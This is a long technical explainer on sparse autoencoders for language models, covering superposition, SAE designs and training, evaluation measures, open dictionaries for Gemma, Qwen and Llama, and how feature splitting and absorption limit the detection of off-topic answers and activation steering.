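# Sparse autoencoders for finding features in language models and detecting off-topic internal directions

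## Activations, directions and what counts as off-topic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will match something a person can name, such as a topic or a hesitant tone. If this worked well enough, someone could monitor the units while a model writes and notice that an answer had drifted from the question, or that something odd was happening inside the model before it showed in the text.

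McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give a good example of drift in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to explain how to calculate probability while they pushed its internal state toward the idea of body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying. Anyone who reads the question and the answer can tell that the answer is off-topic, but it is much less obvious which number inside the model, if any, carries that information.

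### What is inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Llama 3 family has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For every token in the text so far, the model holds a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 80 layers, and each list is 8,192 numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

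Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then works on each token separately, using a wide row of simple units called neurons (28,672 per layer in the 70B size). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from the running list, which it calls the residual stream, and adding their results back into it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

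Attention makes off-topic detection possible. When the model writes "standing", the activations at that token can include information that attention carried over from the word "probability" in the question. Without this transfer, the activations at "standing" would contain no information about the question, so measuring them couldn't show that the word is off-topic.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.3-70B, a 300-token answer produces 300 activations at each layer and 24,000 across all layers, each with 8,192 entries, which is too many numbers to read by eye. The usual way to extract information from an activation is to pick a direction, meaning a vector of length one in the same space, and take the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is a single number that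 measures how far the activation points along the direction.

For example, if an activation had two entries, (3, 4), instead of 8,192, its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Its dot product with (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first direction, would be 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If one of these directions represented "body positions", the dot product with it would roughly measure how much of that idea the activation contains.

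### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

The first step is to find the directions. The individual entries of the residual stream don't help with this. The 2021 paper points out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 512th entry, for example, to mean anything in particular. Neurons are better candidates because each one passes its input through its own nonlinear function. This distinguishes it from all the other directions in the MLP and can make training more likely to align it with a meaningful property.

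Some neurons do correspond to a single concept. Many others seemed impossible to interpret because they were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two other observations that turned researchers away from neurons: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

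Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out what became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. It assumes that a model represents each feature, meaning a property such as "this passage is about bridges", as a direction. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at *nearly* right angles, since that number grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of around ±0.01. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, which causes a little interference between features.

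The model's neurons far outnumber the dimensions they share. By the middle of Llama-3.3-70B, forty layers with about 1.15 million neurons in total have added their outputs to the same 8,192 numbers, which is 140 neurons per dimension.

The toy model in the 2022 paper has five features but only two dimensions. When the features are present most of the time, the trained model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the model represents all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each of its neighbours measures 0.31 despite being absent. A threshold can screen that out. But if two features are active together with one idle feature between them, the idle feature measures 0.62 and the two active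 ones only 0.19 each. The scheme therefore works only if such coincidences are unusual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, likewise requires that features be rare enough and the interference tolerable.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about real language models. The demonstration used tiny networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence and that they can interpret most neurons directly.

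SAEs are built on the assumption that the hypothesis is roughly right. If only a few of a great many directions are active at any token, a second network can be trained to estimate which ones. Each unit of this network is called a latent, and it has its own direction and an activation value at each token, which is usually zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), like many other papers, calls these units "features". The term is convenient but can mislead, because a latent belongs to the SAE and is only a candidate for a property that the language model itself represents.

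### Four meanings of "off-topic detector"

One of the latents in the SAE for Llama-3.3-70B has a label about listing human body positions, and McKenzie and colleagues used its direction for the push. It is a topic latent, which means it fires when its subject comes up, whether or not anyone asked about that subject. It should fire on "standing", "sitting" and "lying" in the derailed probability answer, but also on a good answer to a request for five basic yoga poses, so its firing doesn't show that the text is off-topic. The famous example of a topic latent is the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Its weak activations also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, and interference is one of several explanations they consider. In a mathematics tutor, where body positions are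 rarely relevant, the body-positions latent could usefully flag off-topic text, but only text about that subject.

Most people would take an off-topic detector to be a mismatch latent, one that fires when the response fails to answer the prompt. Being off-topic in this sense is a relation between two texts, so the natural test is to keep the response fixed and change the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues collected one ordinary answer to each of 38 how-to questions, then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the wrong question. Every answer appears once in the matched set and once in the shuffled set, so a latent for omelettes should score about the same on both. A latent with clearly different scores must be responding to something about the pairing, though this could be the abrupt change of subject rather than the mismatch itself.

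Mismatch is also hard to locate at a single token. The word "standing" might begin a relevant probability example, such as finding the chance that a randomly chosen person is sitting when four out of ten are standing. A detector that fires at the first mention of posture would wrongly flag that answer, and one that waits until the answer is clearly off-topic is less likely to be useful.

Detecting steering itself is a different task. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activation at each token. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (3, 4) gives (4.2, 5.6), and the measurement along that direction goes from 5 to 7. An injection signal would indicate that something had been added to the model's internal state from outside, whatever the text looks like. The measurement along "body positions" cannot do this alone, because an ordinary passage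 about yoga raises it too. The signal would have to be something like a strong "body positions" component in a context that gives no reason for one.

Finally, the anomaly signal marks text as unusual compared with a reference set, so the result depends on which set is chosen. A paragraph on standing and lying down looks unusual among answers to mathematics questions but normal among physiotherapy leaflets, where a correct explanation of probability would be the outlier.

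The table shows how an ideal version of each signal would behave in five situations. The anomaly column assumes a reference set of English answers to mathematics questions.

| Situation | "Body positions" latent | Mismatch latent | Injection signal | Anomaly signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability question, strong push toward body positions, answer about standing and sitting | fires | fires | fires | fires |
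| Question about yoga poses, no push, good answer | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Probability question, no push, answer about brewing coffee | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| Probability question, weak push toward body positions, correct answer | may fire | silent | fires | silent |
| Probability question, no push, correct answer in Welsh | silent | silent | silent | fires |

All four agree on the first row, which is the kind of answer a steering experiment produces. Someone who tests a latent only on these derailed answers against normal ones can get excellent results without knowing which of the four they have found.

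### Measuring how well a detector works

Each of these signals is a number, so detecting off-topic answers requires choosing a threshold. Suppose a tester has 100 off-topic answers and 100 on-topic ones, scores each by the latent's highest value on any token, and flags those that score above 0.5. If this flags 80 of the off-topic answers and 5 of the on-topic ones, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%.

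Those figures come from a test in which half of the answers were off-topic. In real use the proportion might be one in a hundred. Out of 10,000 answers, the same detector would catch 80 of the 100 off-topic answers and flag 495 of the 9,900 on-topic ones, so about 86% of its alarms would be false.

Both rates change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises them across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a random off-topic answer scores higher than a random on-topic one, with ties counting half. Suppose three off-topic answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three on-topic answers score 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The off-topic answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.2 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about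 0.89. Random guessing would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would get 1.

Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups' averages in units of their spread. Here, it is a latent's average activation for off-topic text minus its average for on-topic text, divided by the standard deviation pooled over both groups. If the off-topic average is 0.05, the on-topic average is 0.01 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.05, d is 0.8. A negative d means the latent has a higher average activation for on-topic text.

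A latent can have a large effect size by convention, meaning a d of at least 0.8, and still be poor at identifying individual off-topic answers. The strongest latent that McKenzie and colleagues found with their shuffled pairs averaged 0.055 on off-topic pairs and 0.007 on on-topic ones, nearly an eightfold difference, but the values vary so much within each group that d is only 0.85. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.85 would mean an AUROC of about 0.73, and a threshold that limited false alarms to 5% would catch about one in five off-topic answers. Latent values don't follow bell curves, since most of them are zero, so the true figures could be better or worse.

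## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into latents

AUROC and Cohen's d are both calculated from a latent's activation values, which an SAE computes from the thousands of numbers in an activation. The SAE's encoder turns the activation into a long list of latent values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation. Training adjusts both parts to make the approximation close while keeping most latent values at zero. It uses no labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each latent means, if it means anything.

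### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be the activation, with n entries, and z the list of latent values, with m entries. In current dictionaries m is often 16 or more times n. The encoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table with one row of n numbers for each latent. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of x with that latent's row and adds the latent's bias, a single number from b_enc, to get its pre-activation. The function f then sets most pre-activations to zero. In the simplest design, f is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

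The decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds up the results, and adds b_dec, a vector that is the same for every token. If 50 of 65,536 latents are active, x̂ is the sum of 50 scaled directions and b_dec.

A latent's encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder direction, which can differ from the row, determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Detection uses the row and steering uses the direction, so a latent may be good for one and poor for the other.

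Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse approximation of x.

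Rescaling alone can lower this loss, since halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing x̂. Many researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each latent value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

### A worked example with three directions

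In a small example, a model's activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents. The latents' decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b_dec is zero. The activation is x = (1.2, 1.6).

Two codes rebuild x exactly. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) gives 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6). The code (0, 0, 2) gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is zero for both, but the latent values add up to 2.8 in the first code and 2.0 in the second. The second code, which uses a single latent, therefore has the lower loss.

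This is the right answer if the model stores one feature along (0.6, 0.8). But if the model stores two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both were present, then the true description is (1.2, 1.6, 0). The loss is still lower for the other description, because it doesn't depend on which features the model actually stores.

The encoder also has to find the code (0, 0, 2). Suppose each encoder row equals the matching decoder direction. The three dot products with x are then 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. A ReLU with no bias keeps all three, so x̂ is (2.4, 3.2), twice x. Adding a bias of −1.6 to every latent changes the pre-activations to −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the ReLU returns (0, 0, 0.4). Now only the correct latent is active, but its value is 0.4 instead of 2.0. Researchers call this kind of underestimate "shrinkage".

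A JumpReLU avoids it by replacing the subtraction with a threshold. It sets every pre-activation below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With no bias and a threshold of 1.7, the values 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 become 0, 0 and 2.0, and the SAE rebuilds x exactly. A real encoder has more freedom, since its rows need not match the decoder directions, but Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used a similar toy case in *Jumping Ahead* to argue for the threshold.

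The L1 penalty also shrinks latent values, even when the encoder has picked the right latent. If only the third latent is active, with value a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 the best value is 1.8, because lowering a from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 of squared error but removes 0.08 of penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested trained SAEs for this effect by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them.

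Mild shrinkage does little harm to a detector, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Losing weak signals is a bigger problem. An activation of strength 1.5 along (0.6, 0.8) gives a latent of zero with either the bias of −1.6 or the threshold of 1.7, while a plain dot product with the direction would return 1.5. An answer that has only begun to drift off topic might produce such a weak signal.

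### Training an SAE

Training a sparse autoencoder starts with collecting activations. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the interpretability company Goodfire runs text through the language model, stores each token's activation in a buffer, shuffles the buffer and writes it to disk. Without the shuffle, a training batch could consist largely of neighbouring tokens from one conversation. The language model stays fixed throughout.

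Most groups also rescale the activations to a standard average length. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba also filtered out activations of extreme length, many of which came from the first token of a sequence.

The training text affects which latents an SAE learns. Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, because SAEs trained on web text produced interesting latents that transferred less well to chat. A broader mix of chat and web text gave more diverse latents, but many more of them were dead or very rare, possibly because there were fewer training examples for each latent.

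Passage length also matters for off-topic detection. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on passages of 64 tokens and listed this as a possible limitation. A question and a full answer rarely fit into 64 tokens, so the training passages would seldom contain both the question and the later part of its answer. The SAE would therefore have few examples from which to learn a latent for a mismatch between them.

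The next choice is the layer. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because it took less compute to process than the wider MLP layer and because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features before the model specialised in predicting the next token. Neither group chose its layer with off-topic text in mind. A mismatch latent can only appear in a layer late enough for attention to have carried over information from the question.

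The experimenter must also choose the number of latents and the sparsity. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. They found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. An individual can train a smaller SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 500 million tokens. Each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

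In each training step, the program takes a batch of about 4,000 activations, computes z, x̂ and the loss, and adjusts the weights and biases slightly to lower the loss. Training on 500 million tokens takes roughly 120,000 steps.

Afterwards, the experimenter checks for dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. A latent that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives no signal to revive it. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which left roughly 12 million working latents in the largest.

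Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE after two changes. They initialized each encoder row as a copy of the latent's decoder direction, and they added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to predict the error the live ones leave. Qwen-Scope also used the extra loss and had almost no dead latents. When someone searches a dictionary, dead latents are mostly wasted space, because they can't raise false alarms.

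### Five ways to make the code sparse

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 variants of the basic design. The ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty is the oldest common design, and its drawback is the shrinkage described above. Goodfire still used it for its first Llama SAE, partly to save time and partly because newer designs tend to have some latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

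TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4, drops the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the worked example gives (0, 0, 2). The experimenter can set the sparsity exactly, and the re-optimised values showed no systematic shrinkage. However, every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or part of a dense line of mathematics. A latent's value also depends on the other latents. If k others have larger pre-activations, it is set to zero, even if it would have fired in a simpler passage. A detector built on that latent could therefore stop firing for reasons unrelated to the topic.

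*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened the TopK rule by keeping the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so that only the average number of latents per token was k. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Because the batch rule makes the code for one token depend on the other tokens in the batch, BatchTopK uses one fixed threshold instead after training.

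JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent and a penalty on the number of active latents, whatever their values. The thresholds are hard to train. A small change to one usually moves it past no pre-activation in the batch, so the loss stays the same and provides no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the missing gradient from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold, whose width must also be chosen. The original penalty also made it hard to reach a particular sparsity without trial and error. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead used a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target number of active latents. It also added a second penalty on latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

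The choice between these variants probably matters less than one might expect from the number of papers about them. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on reconstruction, and five human raters judged the latents of both about equally interpretable. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting.

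The Matryoshka SAE changes the training loss and can be combined with these activation functions. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times. The first reconstruction used only the first 2,048 latents, the second used the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of all five errors, so the early latents have to cover general properties on their own. With 40 latents active on average, this version explained 70% of the variance, against 72% for plain BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. But it greatly reduced absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken its place.

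### Measuring what the SAE keeps

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a very crude guess, which is to predict the average activation every time:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance of activations from x̄ is 10 and the SAE's average squared error is 3, the SAE explains 70% of the variance. Some papers report the other 30%, called the fraction of variance unexplained.

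Explained variance means little without L0, the average number of active latents per token, because an SAE can approximate an activation more closely by using more latents. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% explained variance with an L0 below 300 for all three of their SAEs.

A second measure tests whether the SAE keeps what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and records how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss recovered puts this on a scale where 0% is as bad as replacing x with zeros and 100% is as good as leaving x alone:

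loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros 12.0 and the loss with x̂ 2.2, the SAE recovers 98%. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss so much. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%, yet Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The increase in loss, 0.2 in the example, is a better measure.

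Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE can score well on these measures without revealing any structure. With unlimited latents, it could keep one for every possible activation and reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, found a milder version of this problem. Larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better, but those without a Matryoshka-like hierarchy can be worse at isolating a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also found a mismatch between reconstruction and latent quality on artificial data whose true features they knew.

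The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct is the remainder, x − x̂. If the SAE explains 70% of the variance, the remainder holds the other 30%, which no latent captures. A property that accounts for 0.1% of the variance could be entirely in the remainder and barely affect the explained variance. So the model may have a direction for mismatch even if a search through the dictionary finds no latent for it. Larger dictionaries shrink the remainder, but Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) cites early evidence that size alone won't eliminate it.

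The remainder also affects experiments that remove a latent. Goodfire's method changes the latent values, decodes them, and adds back the original remainder, which preserves whatever the SAE missed. In the worked example, the ReLU encoder gave the third latent 0.4 and left a remainder of (0.96, 1.28). Removing the latent and adding back the remainder leaves only that remainder, which still has 80% of the activation's original strength along (0.6, 0.8). Because the experiment removed only a fifth of what it was supposed to remove, someone might conclude that the latent has no influence on the model.

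### Open dictionaries in 2026

In the 1990s, researchers were already learning large dictionaries from images and describing each image with a few of the dictionary's elements. In 2023 several groups trained SAEs on small language models, and Anthropic's first result came from a model with a single layer. The 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 showed that the method could run on large commercial models. But both models are closed, so outsiders can't apply those dictionaries to them.

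Users can now download ready-made dictionaries for open models. The two largest collections in the table below are Gemma Scope 2, from Google, and Qwen-Scope. All the sizes are for residual-stream SAEs, and "k" stands for 1,024. "Chat" means a model trained further to follow instructions.

| Language model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | L0 | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | all | 16k or 256k | 10 or 100 | base and chat |
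| Gemma 3, same five sizes | four selected | 16k, 64k, 256k or 1m | 10, 50 or 150 | base and chat |
| Qwen3-1.7B | all 28 | 32k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3-8B | all 36 | 64k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5-2B | all 24 | 32k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5-9B | all 32 | 64k | 50 or 100 | base |
| Qwen3.5-27B | all 64 | 80k | 50 or 100 | chat |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all 48 | 32k (L0 50) or 128k (L0 100) | 50 or 100 | base |
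| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all 40 | 32k (L0 50) or 128k (L0 100) | 50 or 100 | base |

The four selected Gemma layers lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. In the 27B model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Gemma Scope 2 also has SAEs for attention and MLP outputs, along with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. A smaller release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, covers every residual-stream layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B.

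One Qwen3-8B dictionary has an encoder and a decoder with 65,536 × 4,096 weights each, or about 540 million in total. A full set for all 36 layers has 19 billion, more than twice as many as the language model, so most users will want to pick one or two layers. For a first search on Gemma 3, a 256k dictionary with an L0 of 50 at one of the four selected layers is a sensible choice.

Goodfire's dictionaries are the main option for Llama. One takes activations from layer 19 of the 8B chat model, and another from an intermediate layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which McKenzie and colleagues used in their study. Goodfire trained both on chat data. It deprecated its demo and API in February 2026, so users now have to run the weights themselves.

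The Llama-3.3-70B dictionary may not be ideal for detection, because Goodfire developed its dictionaries with steering in mind and an off-topic detector is a classifier. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with small, very sparse dictionaries near the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from larger ones nearer the beginning or the end. Goodfire also withheld about 3.5% of the 70B dictionary's latents from its public service, some because they were dead and others because they related to harmful content. Anyone looking for anomalies through that service would have missed the latents related to harmful content.

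### Using a dictionary on the wrong layer or model

Each of these SAEs fits one location in one model. Every layer's residual stream has the same number of entries, so software will apply an SAE for layer 31 to layer 40 without an error message. McDougall and colleagues note that the typical length of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and locations, and the SAE's thresholds don't adjust for this difference.

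In the worked example, with the JumpReLU threshold of 1.7, suppose activations at another layer are half as long, so that x becomes (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are then 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and no latent fires. If activations are twice as long, x becomes (2.4, 3.2), all three latents fire, and x̂ is (4.8, 6.4), double the true activation. The model may also use different directions at the other layer, which rescaling wouldn't fix. A TopK SAE is no more reliable, since it returns k active latents for any input, even a meaningless one.

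Differences in layer numbering can easily cause this mistake. Gemma Scope 2 numbers layers from 0, while the overview of Qwen-Scope numbers them from 1. Computing explained variance on a few thousand tokens before starting a search should expose a serious error.

A mismatch between base and chat model is subtler. McDougall and colleagues made their chat dictionaries by training the base ones further on responses from the chat models. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind in which most latents survived this step. Goodfire, however, found that latents trained on a non-chat model transferred less well to chat applications. It suggests this is because many latents that strongly influence behaviour fire on the special tokens that structure a conversation, which ordinary text doesn't contain.

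These findings are compatible. Most latents concern the content of text, which base and chat models both process, so overall reconstruction can be good even when a small group of chat-specific latents is missing. Off-topic detection could easily depend on that group, because a mismatch latent has to relate an answer to the user's request. Someone who applies a base Qwen-Scope dictionary to a chat model should measure explained variance separately on the tokens that mark conversation turns, because a good average over all tokens could hide a poor fit there.

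## Feature splitting and absorption: when one concept is spread over several latents

Even a dictionary that fits the model and layer may have no single latent that covers a whole concept. Several latents may each cover part of it, or one latent may cover nearly all of it but fail to activate on a few kinds of text. Someone looking for an off-topic detector who keeps only the best-scoring latent can therefore miss whole categories of off-topic answers.

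### Splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an example that Anthropic researchers found in 2023. The smaller dictionary had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

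In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate), and counted any rise above 0.03 as a split. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

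Splitting does limited harm, since the pieces are easy to recognise and combine, but a search that ranks latents one at a time can overlook a split feature. If a mismatch feature split into one latent for technical questions and one for personal requests, each would miss about half of the off-topic answers in a mixed test set, and both might rank too low for anyone to examine.

### The first-letter experiments

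Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature because a more specific latent fires there and also supplies the general feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues named the effect and measured it using words' first letters, for which the right answer is always known.

"A is for Absorption" gave Gemma-2-2B prompts made of lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a word whose letter the model had to supply. The paper trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on labelled activations at that word. It then searched dictionaries with 16k and 65k latents from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, for the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to each probe. The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary. In very sparse dictionaries, they were rarely wrong when they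 fired but missed many words, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 caught more words but raised more false alarms.

One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". Another latent, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. This second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

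The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero, and the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction along the probe, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented and used "starts with S" on this word, but anyone watching the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

To measure how common this was, Chanin and colleagues collected the words that the probe classified correctly but for which all of the letter's main latents were inactive. For each word, they estimated how much each active latent contributed to the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the wrong ones. They counted a case as absorption if the largest contribution exceeded the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with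 the probe. The absorption rate is the fraction of all correctly classified words that met these criteria.

This measure is conservative because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or two specific latents share the role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

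Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of dictionaries and found absorption in every one. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a first-letter test on a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. It counts full absorption when the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This definition would suit off-topic detection better than the first-letter test because it doesn't require a one-token answer from the model and could also apply at late layers.

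### Why a sparse code favours absorption

Suppose a general feature lies along (1, 0) and a specific one along (0, 1), and the specific one never appears without the general one. When both are present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The faithful code uses one latent for each feature, both with a value of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2 times the sparsity coefficient and its L0 is 2. But a single latent with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 also gives (1, 1), with an L1 penalty of 1.41 times the coefficient and an L0 of 1.

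The general latent must now be zero whenever the specific one fires, or the reconstruction would count the general feature twice. This is easy to achieve with the right encoder weights. If the general latent's encoder row is (1, −1) and the specific latent's is (0, 1.41), their dot products with the activation (1, 0) are 1 and 0, and with (1, 1) they are 0 and 1.41. The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly.

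If the general feature is present at 25% of tokens and the specific one at 5%, absorption lowers the average sum of latent values from 0.30 to 0.27 and the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25, without increasing error. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. The SAE recovered both features when they appeared independently, but it learned the absorbing code when the specific feature appeared only with the general one.

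Training without an L1 penalty can still reward absorption. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder has a limited number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small BatchTopK SAE.

Absorption can occur even if the specific feature doesn't always come with the general one. When it did so 95% of the time, the general latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 wherever both features were present. In another run, the specific feature always came with the general one, but the general feature's strength varied. The general latent's value was then only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption can make a detector with a threshold miss relevant text because the latent fires too weakly.

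### What absorption does to a detector

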